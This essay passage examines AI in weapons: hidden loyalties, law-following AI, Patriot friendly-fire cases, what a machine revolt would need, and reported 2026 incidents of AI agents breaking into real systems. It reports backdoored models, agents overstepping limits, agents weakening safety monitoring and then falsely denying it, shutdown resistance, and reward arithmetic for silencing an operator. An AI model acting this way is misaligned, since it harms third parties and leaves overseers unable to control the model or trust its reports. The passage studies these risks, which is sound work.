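A second possibility is a hidden loyalty. Someone with access to an AI system during its training could secretly make it serve one person. The system would behave normally in tests and in service until that person needed it. The plotter could be an AI company executive who holds no public office. Part of this route has some experimental support. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023, and to insert flaws when told that it was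 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. But a single trigger is far simpler than loyalty to a person across many unforeseen situations, and nobody has publicly demonstrated such a loyalty in a weapon.

The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few people in a company or government could have much better AI than anyone else and use it to plan a coup, break into networks, influence officials or design weapons. They would not need armed machines at the start. The AI Security Institute has tested OpenAI's models on one of these skills, breaking into networks.

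Davidson and colleagues want developers to build AI systems that will not help with coups, and they want outside experts to check those systems for hidden loyalties. They would also give several bodies access to the strongest systems, so that no small group has sole access. These precautions are easier to take while an army still consists mostly of people, because those people can enforce them.

A commenter on the report on the forum LessWrong warns that a plotter who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. A misaligned system, one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, could then take power for itself. The soldiers the plotter wants to bypass are among the people who could have switched the machines off. The commenter also argues that if AI systems seized a country and then handed it over as instructed, that would be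 some evidence that developers had aligned them.

### Weapons that refuse unlawful orders

One answer to the danger of blind obedience is to build machines that sometimes refuse orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents, which are systems that carry out computer tasks as well as a human expert, to obey the law. The law would place duties directly on the agents without giving them the rights of a legal person. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says that governments should verify that agents obey the law before giving them any official power, and that agents should obey it even when instructed not to.

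Many armies require soldiers to disobey flagrantly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. A similar rule for machines would require them to understand orders. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone could not tell a crime from a lawful attack. The rule would make more sense for a general-purpose model that plans missions or passes orders to simpler weapons. Designers could give those weapons only crude limits, such as a ban on attacking inside their own country's borders. Ukraine could not have accepted that limit, because it has been fighting an invasion on its own soil.

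Even a capable model would depend on the information people gave it. Iran's government called the protests terrorism, but the UN rapporteur found that the available evidence did not support that description. A model given only the government's reports could classify an attack as lawful. A ruler can also change the law by declaring an emergency. In Moscow in 1991, the Soviet vice-president signed decrees as acting president while Yeltsin issued decrees declaring the new authorities illegal. A weapon designed to follow the law would have had to determine whose decrees to obey on the first morning of the coup, with much of the press shut down.

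Commanders object that they can't fully command a weapon that is able to refuse. It might misread a lawful order in battle and refuse it. Enemies might also learn to trigger refusals, perhaps by painting red crosses on ammunition lorries. The risk would be lower if the weapon could refuse only flagrantly unlawful orders, and could only stop rather than take action of its own. These limits would also keep refusal distinct from revolt. Some risk would remain, and an army losing a war would be tempted to switch the feature off.

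Whoever holds an override for a weapon's mistaken refusals can also use it to order an unlawful attack. A state could require two people, such as a commander and a judge, to use the override together. People could then refuse unlawful orders again, though far fewer of them than in a battalion.

Developers may also be unable to make lawful behaviour last. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns that an agent might comply during testing and behave differently when supervision weakens. A government that controls the training of its weapons could also remove the restriction deliberately. Law-following AI would therefore probably work better against a rebellious general or a plotter inside a company, who may not control the software, than against a ruler who does. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, cautiously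 call it a "plausibly desirable" form of the technology.

### What governments have used at home so far

No government has been documented using a weapon that picks its own human targets against the country's own population. Several governments have used armed drones within their own borders, but with human pilots. In 2025, Haiti's government, with help from foreign contractors, began attacking gangs in Port-au-Prince with explosive drones. The police could barely enter many of the neighbourhoods attacked. One strike that September killed at least eight children. The pilots could have refused to fly, but the drone attacks needed far fewer pilots than a ground assault would have needed police officers.

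Israel's army installed a remote-controlled turret at a checkpoint in Hebron in 2022. It can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. The turret is closer to a police weapon than the drones over Port-au-Prince are, but a human operator decides whom to shoot. The Palestinians who pass it live under military occupation and are not Israeli citizens.

The first autonomous attack of this kind might be hard to recognise, because the government that ordered it would probably control the site, the wreckage and the investigators.

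## How faults and misidentification turn weapons on their own side

Weapons with automated targeting have already killed people on their own side. Some of these deaths were from friendly fire, which is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, and others were from accidents with machinery. None came from a revolt, because the machines had no aims of their own. A weapon can mistake a friend for an enemy, a part or a program can fail, or two systems that each work as designed can interact in a way nobody foresaw. Many accidents involve more than one of these causes.

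### Two aircraft over Iraq

The Patriot is an American air-defence system with a radar, a crewed control station and missile launchers. Its computer classifies objects partly by how they fly. In semi-automatic mode a person must approve each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

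In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. According to the Ministry of Defence's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code, but received no answer. The crew fired, and both men in the Tornado died instantly.

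The inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler IFF mode that every coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider airspace. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

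The day after a Patriot crew mistook a friendly jet for an anti-radiation missile, another Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery and damaged its radar, as the Associated Press reported at the time, but nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders put the launchers on standby so they could take a second look before anything fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, describes how this precaution failed on 2 April. Radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires at once. With no missile to hit, the interceptor locked on to a nearby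 US Navy F/A-18 with its own seeker and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, presents that last step only as a possible explanation. He also writes that the crew had to approve the attack on the Tornado, but the launch at the F/A-18 was automatic. A person was therefore in the loop when the Tornado was shot down and on the loop when the F/A-18 was, and neither arrangement prevented the mistake.

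### What the inquiries blamed

The American inquiry into the Tornado's loss found no negligence and said the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The inquiry into White's death attributed more of the cause to operators at two Patriot batteries (Ricks, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, 2004). An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer who gave the "ready" order for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews in both cases had done what the Army taught them. White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, said, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible."

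The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found problems beyond the crews' actions. The main IFF system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriots, warships and radar aircraft shared too little information. The Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at the areas the Patriots were defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers' skill at tracking everything else in the air had "atrophied" after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles.

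The panel still called the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The system engaged all nine missiles, and none did any damage. Crews who waited longer before firing might have spared the Tornado, but might also have let a missile through.

### Broken parts and lost links

A software fault can also kill a weapon's users by stopping it from firing. In February 1991 a Patriot at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. Its computer tracked targets less precisely the longer it ran without a restart. Engineers already had a correction but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running so long, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents.

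People also suspected software after an accident in South Africa on 12 October 2007. During an exercise at Lohatla, a twin-barrelled anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired along a line of other guns, killing nine soldiers. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, reported the next day that a computerised gun had sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. But the defence minister told parliament that technicians had just repaired the gun and that it fired one short burst. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) puts the burst at an eighth of a second, while Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reports eight shells in two seconds.

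A military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure between the gun's hand-operated controls and the gearbox that turned it. The board found sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type. Semono's *Lekota* (2008) reports that a pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The police also ruled out software. One defence-technology executive told Engelbrecht that the army had probably left off the end-stops, which keep a gun from turning outside a set arc. Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) quoted an analyst at Jane's who said within days of the incident that this was "not a robot gone out of control". He was right about that, but his theory that a jammed shell had set off the ammunition differed from the board's finding.

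On 13 September 2009 the US Air Force attacked one of its own drones, an armed MQ-9 Reaper that was flying towards Tajikistan after controllers lost contact with it over Afghanistan. An F-15E hit its engine with a missile, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*. The controller regained control at the last minute and steered the drone into a mountainside. The Air Force's statement, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, reported no injuries.

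The Reaper was out of control for a while, but it did not attack anyone because it needed a person to fire its weapons. Other American drones that lost contact that year crashed. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009) describes one of them, a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile. A drone allowed to choose its own targets could do much more damage after losing its link, since it might keep attacking in the wrong place.

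### Failures in recent tests and in Ukraine

Recent failures of autonomous craft have mostly been collisions, stalls and crashes. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an autonomous boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California the month before, and that a second one had hit it and leapt over its deck. In an earlier test, an autonomous boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters traced both accidents to software failures and human error. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats had shut themselves down during another Navy exercise that May. Shutting down is a sensible response to a fault in a test, but it leaves a stationary boat in the way of those behind it.

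There is no well-documented case from Ukraine of a drone choosing its own target and hitting the soldiers who launched it. The best-documented failure of an autonomous weapon there, the Russian drone that missed its target in Zaporizhzhia, harmed civilians on the other side. Most drones that choose their own targets start searching only over enemy territory, where few friendly troops are in danger. Armies also have good reason to keep friendly-fire accidents secret; the American military took more than 20 months to publish its findings on the F/A-18.

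### Why a classifier that is 99% accurate can be wrong half the time

Suppose a radar is tracking 1,000 aircraft, 10 of them hostile, and a classifier is right 99% of the time about both hostile and friendly ones. On average, it flags 9.9 of the 10 hostile aircraft as hostile, along with 1% of the 990 friendly ones, which is another 9.9. If the weapon attacks everything the classifier flags, half of its attacks hit its own side.

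The result depends heavily on how many friends are in the area. The classifier in this table is equally accurate in every row.

| Situation | Enemies attacked | Friends attacked | Share of attacks that hit friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hostile, 500 friendly | 495 | 5 | 1% |
| 10 hostile, 990 friendly | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 10 hostile, 40,000 friendly | 9.9 | 400 | 98% |
| 10 hostile, 990 friendly, with an independent second check that is also 99% accurate | 9.8 | 0.1 | 1% |

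The third row uses roughly the ratio the Defense Science Board gave for Iraq in 2003, 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The real Patriots did far better than 99%, since they shot down two aircraft in 41,000 sorties. But those were 2 of their 11 engagements, or 18%, a share the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. (*Machine Failing* counts 3 of 12 because it includes the F-16's attack on the battery, in which the Patriot did not fire.) The error rate per aircraft tracked is unknown because some flights passed several batteries and others passed none.

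In the table, a second check helps a great deal only because its errors are independent of the first check's. In the Tornado case the checks overlapped, because the Patriot's criteria for a hostile missile included the lack of an IFF reply, and the crew then had that same missing reply as confirmation.

Armies can also reduce friendly fire by demanding stronger evidence before they shoot, but then they let more enemies through. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. According to officials' preliminary account in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024), the defenders may have mistaken it for an American drone that was returning at the same time, and nobody tried to shoot it down.

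Whether current AI is too unreliable for autonomous weapons therefore depends on where people would use them. A classifier that is good enough for targeting a column of enemy tanks could be disastrous in crowded allied airspace, or when used to list suspected fighters in a city.

### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways nobody has foreseen. They are also tightly coupled, which means one failure leads to the next before anyone can work out what is happening.

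His main example, which Scharre retells, was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. The backup cooling did not work because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. Another valve then opened to release pressure and stuck, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the stuck one.

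Scharre thinks the Patriot shootdowns fit this theory, and that war makes such accidents more likely because an enemy is trying to confuse the system. *Machine Failing* only partly agrees. The false track before the F/A-18 shootdown probably came from several Patriot radars following the same aircraft at close range, which would have been hard to predict. But IFF's poor performance was well known, and testers had already found that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. *Machine Failing* blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors build to a fixed specification, and soldiers try the result only after major changes have become too expensive.

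This explanation fits the Tornado case better than Perrow's does, since people knew about several of the faults and could have corrected them. Hawley's experience also suggests that the failures were foreseeable. In 1992 he wrote a paper about the dangers of automating air defence, and he recalls one of the Army's investigators saying that it had predicted everything that went wrong in Iraq. Yet Hawley also calls the shootdowns "normal accidents" in Perrow's sense. He writes that specialists like him can predict what kinds of mistakes people and automated systems will make together, but not when or how often. Perrow's theory doesn't give a rate either. An accident that is inevitable "eventually" could happen next week or in 300 years, and an army deciding whether to buy a weapon needs to know which is more likely.

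Interactions between enemy weapons may be even harder to predict, because each side keeps its software secret and neither can test how the two will interact. In Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, compares this to two Amazon booksellers whose programs kept raising their prices in response to each other, until a book about flies was listed at $23.7 million. Sharkey fears that two swarms could escalate a battle in the same way before their commanders understood what was happening. This has not happened in war, and in the closest case, that of the F-16 and the Patriot, a pilot decided to fire.

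### An error that repeats until something stops it

Scharre worries more about how much damage a faulty weapon could do before anyone stopped it. He compares such a weapon to a runaway gun, a machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger. The gunner can at least break the ammunition belt (Common Dreams, 2021). An autonomous weapon out of radio contact could repeat its mistake until it ran out of ammunition.

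The damage a faulty weapon can do depends on how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long people need to notice the fault and stop it. Scharre compares weapons that attack radars. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has chosen. Israel's Harpy searches for more than two and a half hours, so it has many more chances to find a wrong target, but it can hit only one. A reusable drone with the same software and several missiles could hit a wrong target with each missile. If a whole fleet had the same fault, it could cause what Scharre calls "mass fratricide".

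Soldiers' mistakes are usually more varied, though the Patriot crews were a partial exception because the Army had taught all of them to trust the same computer. But commanders could still intervene. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriots from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and they did not fire again in that campaign. If a batch of drones without radio links took off with a faulty target file, nobody could give them such an order.

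Mass friendly fire by autonomous weapons is still hypothetical. *AI and Autonomy in War*, a report by the American defence research organisation CNA, concludes that the dangers people commonly fear from military AI pose little real risk of friendly fire. It argues that these fears overlook the fact that armies use weapons as part of a larger process with other checks. But the Patriots also belonged to such a process, and several of its checks failed together. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, suggests that pairing people with machines would not be enough by itself to prevent unintended harm.

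### How often people hit their own side

People have caused deadlier friendly-fire incidents than the Patriots did. In April 1994 two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people (GAO, 1997). In March 2001 a Navy pilot mistook an observation post on a Kuwaiti training range for his target and dropped three bombs on it, killing six people, three fewer than the South African gun killed (Rhem, 2001, *Pilot Error Caused Bombing Deaths at Kuwaiti Range*).

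Friendly fire still brings down military aircraft. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that an American aircraft brought down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three American F-15Es in March, and a US cruiser had shot down a Navy F/A-18 in December 2024. The Pentagon responded to the latest case by replacing the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". These cases are a poor measure of human error alone, because modern crews depend on computers. The cruiser's Aegis system, for example, can automate everything from tracking to firing.

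Estimates of friendly fire's share of casualties across whole wars vary widely. In 1982 the US Army historian Charles Shrader put it at less than 2% of American casualties in twentieth-century wars. In 1993 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that such figures were much too low and that the true share was probably above 10%. In the Gulf War of 1991, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24%.

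Comparing that 24% with the Patriot's 18% doesn't show that the machine did better, because the first is a share of American deaths and the second is a share of the Patriot's engagements. The Gulf War figure is also high partly because Iraq killed so few Americans. If Iraqi forces had killed ten times as many, the same 35 deaths would have been about 3% of the total.

A fair comparison would give people and machines the same task, information, time to decide and mix of friends and enemies. It would count both the enemies each missed and the friends each hit. It would also need very many trials, because the Patriot's error rate is based on only two mistakes, and one more or one fewer would change it by about half. No such comparison appears to be public. The closest is the Army's testing of new Patriot software, in which crews and computers face simulated attacks together. Hawley wrote in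 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 still happened in these tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

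## What a machine would need in order to revolt, and how much of it exists

The Patriots that shot down allied aircraft did the job their designers had given them, but did it badly. A revolt, in which a machine pursues an aim of its own, could happen only under five conditions:

1. It has an aim that conflicts with its users' aims.
2. It understands enough to treat those users as an obstacle.
3. It commands weapons.
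4. It has fuel, ammunition and repair.
5. Its users fail to stop it.

To stop a weapon, its users need a means of intervening, but they also have to notice the problem and decide to act in time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires people to repeatedly sense what is going on, decide what to do and intervene. Nobody could intervene once the Zaporizhzhia drone was in the air. The Patriot fired at Nathan White's jet before anyone had decided to launch a missile.

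People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, as Chin and colleagues point out. If a bad software update grounds an army's drones during an attack, the commanders lose control of the attack, but the drones haven't revolted. Loss of control is therefore a far broader category than revolt, and much of it can happen without advanced AI.

### An image-recognising drone and a general-purpose model

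The table compares a drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia, which only recognises images, with a general-purpose model that directs many weapons. This kind of large AI model is trained for many tasks and can also plan and use other software.

| Condition | Drone that only recognises images | General-purpose model directing many weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting aim | No | Possible; models have pursued their tasks in ways their makers did not want |
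| Understanding users as an obstacle | No | Yes, since models can reason about operators and monitoring |
| Weapons | One explosive charge | Whatever people connect to it, or whatever it breaks into |
| Fuel, ammunition and repair | One battery for one flight | People supply the weapons and run the computers |
| Users fail to stop it | Often, because many such drones have no radio link | Plausible, if it acts faster than people can check |

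The drone makes no plans and has no concept of an operator, so its dangers have nothing to do with revolt. Training it on more pictures will make it better at recognising lorries but won't give it a reason to attack its own side.

The general-purpose model could meet more of the conditions, though people would have to give it most of what it needs. A lack of supplies would limit how long a revolt lasted more than whether it could begin. A model in command of 500 loaded drones could launch all of them once without help, but people would have to load the next 500. People could also cut the power to the computers the model runs on, if they noticed the revolt in time.

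War might make some of these conditions easier to meet. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that armies in smaller wars might rush poorly tested AI into use, or give it jobs that an exhausted state can no longer staff. Problems might also be harder to notice when many AI systems and people are interacting. But they call this the most speculative part of their study and decline to put numbers on it. They add that the effect could be small because armies value weapons that behave predictably and AI can help people monitor other AI.

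### The Air Force drone that "killed" its operator

The best-known story about a weapon rebelling comes from a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator gave the final yes or no. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so each "no" kept it from earning points. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said, as quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*. In his account, the trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower the operator was using to stop it.

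The story spread widely, and within days Hamilton withdrew it. He told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation, and an Air Force spokesperson said the same. But Hamilton still thought the outcome plausible, and said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that.

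Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no evidence that the test had happened, but could not verify every simulation the Air Force or its partners might have run. The War Zone noted that the press office at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base. That is possible, but the only person who had described the test said it never took place, so the story is not evidence of what any real drone has done.

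If a human had to approve each attack, the story also doesn't explain who approved the one on the operator, or who could approve attacks on the remaining missile sites once the operator was dead. The story works only if the drone may attack whenever nobody tells it not to, which would put the operator on the loop instead of in it. The War Zone also asked why designers would merely deduct points for attacks on their own side when they could block such attacks altogether.

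### When it pays to remove the operator

The thought experiment does describe a real problem in designing machines that learn from points, and a little arithmetic shows how it arises. Suppose there are N targets worth r points each, and the operator vetoes a share v of them. A machine that obeys earns points only for the approved targets. A machine that removes the operator can destroy all of them, but pays a penalty C. It gains v × N × r points from the targets it would otherwise have had to leave alone, so removing the operator pays when

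v × N × r > C

If there are 20 targets worth 10 points each and 30% of them are vetoed, the vetoed targets are worth 0.3 × 20 × 10 = 60 points. The table shows the total score for each course of action under four ways of scoring.

| What the machine does | No penalty for killing the operator | Penalty of 50 | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 100, and full points for vetoed targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
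| Obeys the vetoes | 140 | 140 | 140 | 200 |
| Kills the operator | 200 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Destroys the radio mast | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

A penalty of 50 is too small, because killing the operator still scores 10 points more than obeying. A penalty of 100 is large enough for this mission but not for one twice as long. With 40 targets, the vetoed ones are worth 120 points, so killing the operator again scores more than obeying.

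A penalty for killing the operator, however large, doesn't protect the radio mast. The designers can add a penalty for destroying the mast, but the machine could still fly behind a hill where the signal doesn't reach, or attack before the operator has had time to answer. Each of these tactics is worth the same 60 points, and the designers have to anticipate them all.

A better remedy is to give the machine full points for a target that the operator vetoes. Obeying then earns 200 points, as much as any other option, so the machine gains nothing by silencing the operator. AI researchers call this idea "utility indifference". In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and three colleagues applied it to a machine with a shutdown button. They found that such a machine would have no reason to stop people from pressing the button, but also no reason to keep the button working. The last column of the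 table shows the same weakness, since obeying and destroying the mast both earn 200 points.

Full credit for vetoes also creates a new incentive to propose targets the operator will reject. Suppose the machine loses one point per attack for fuel and risk, so that it earns 9 points for an approved target and 10 for a vetoed one. On the original mission it would earn 14 × 9 + 6 × 10 = 186 points. If it can choose which targets to propose, it can earn 200 by proposing 20 hospitals and collecting 20 vetoes. This harms nobody as long as the operator vetoes every proposal, but the missile sites would still be standing, and a hospital would be destroyed if the operator grew tired and approved one.

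The arithmetic doesn't show how the machine would discover that killing the operator helps it reach its goal. A system that learns by trial and error would have to try it, probably many times, in a simulator that includes an operator who can be killed. The designers would then have a good chance of seeing the problem before anyone armed a real drone. A general-purpose model might reach the same plan by reasoning, without having tried it before, so testing is less reassuring for such a model than for a simpler system.

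Researchers have long disagreed about whether machines would want to rebel at all. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the drive to survive and dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence, and that machines never evolved. Stuart Russell answers this kind of argument with the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even with no instinct for survival.

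The arithmetic supports Russell on this point, because none of its terms stands for survival or power. But it also supports the sceptics in one respect, because the motive comes entirely from how people set up the scoring, and different scoring can remove it.

### AI agents that broke into real systems

No armed machine is known to have attacked its operator for such a reason, but AI agents without weapons have gone well beyond what their makers wanted. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company, a competitor of OpenAI, responded to the disclosure by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found six runs, making up three incidents,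 in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. In August it found a fourth incident, from January.

In all four, a Claude model was taking a hacking test in which it had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the real internet. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is usual in these tests.

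Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and took data from it. An internal research model broke into another company's systems but stopped when it worked out that they were real. Stopping may have been luck, because the model usually carried on when researchers reran it from earlier points in the test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

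The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. Early on, the model wrote that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated and published the package. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It had also tried and failed to get money for a phone number.

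In July, Anthropic initially judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because its own prompt had misled the models. In September, it revised this view and attributed the behaviour to two forms of misalignment: recklessness in pursuing a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions unless the evidence was unambiguous.

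In a simulated repeat of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models roughly 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time. Anthropic is therefore cautious about using these figures to predict real-world behaviour.

Something similar happened when AISI, the UK institute, tested the same model. In 9 of 43 test runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured connection can't explain these runs.

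OpenAI described two cases in October that come closer to the story of the radio mast. Its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

### What the break-ins show about revolt

Some security specialists see these incidents mainly as bad containment. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar describes the OpenAI case as more about containment than about an attacker, and argues that long-established security practices still determine how such cases turn out. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* points out that neither company's models would have hacked anyone without prompting.

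They are right that people had told the models to hack something. Anthropic similarly says such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks for a cyberattack. In its four incidents, it found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything. On this evidence, the models lacked the independent aim that a revolt in the full sense requires.

Military use differs from ordinary use because an army that puts a model in charge of weapons will ask it to attack, and will want it to persist when the task is difficult. Mythos 5 persisted too much and misread the evidence about whom it was harming. A model with the same failings in command of drones could kill people its users wanted to spare, even if it had no aim of its own. If it kept attacking because it took a ceasefire order for a trick or part of an exercise, this would look a lot like a revolt to the people who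 sent the order.

The incidents are stronger evidence that users can fail to stop a machine. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusion, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. It later tested a new monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning after the fact. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. But Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably in tests, and the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the three main incidents.

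Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic's assessment of its own product. The company has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate the four incidents with access to transcripts and staff. Companies have reasons both to play down such behaviour and to advertise their models' capabilities, so an outside investigation should be more convincing.

Researchers have also tested whether a model will let people switch off a machine that it controls. In an experiment by Palisade Research, a language model driving a robot dog resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Two researchers at Google DeepMind had already examined an earlier, software-only version of this test. They argued that such behaviour comes from unclear instructions rather than a drive for self-preservation, because the models had a task to finish and nobody had made clear whether the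 task or shutdown came first. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority, the models complied.

This is good evidence against an instinct for survival. It is less reassuring for a commander, because orders in war are often unclear and sometimes contradict one another. A weapon that stops reliably only when its instructions are clear is safer than one that revolts, but it can still keep going when its users want it to stop.

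### How far general-purpose models direct weapons

By late 2026 there was no public evidence that any army had let a general-purpose model command weapons in combat and choose whom to attack. The autonomous drones in Ukraine run much smaller programs that recognise images. General-purpose models instead help people analyse intelligence, plan operations and write software. For example, the Russian team that built a simulated drone swarm used Claude to write the code, but Claude would not have selected the targets itself.

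Companies have started to close this gap in demonstrations. Early in 2026 the American start-up Scout AI had a large language model turn a written order into instructions for a self-driving vehicle and two drones, which found a truck and blew it up. The model arranged the attack, but a person still made most of the decisions about what to hit by specifying the truck and its rough location.

It is hard to judge how much of this happens in secret. In January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Media reports that later became part of a court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about the role of its technology in the operation. What Anthropic's model Claude did is not public, so outsiders might not know if a general-purpose model had done more than assist with planning.

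### Anthropic against the Pentagon

For now, people decide by contract whether to give a general-purpose model command of weapons, and in 2026 one of these contracts led to a lawsuit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes an appeals court's account of the dispute. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused on 26 February.

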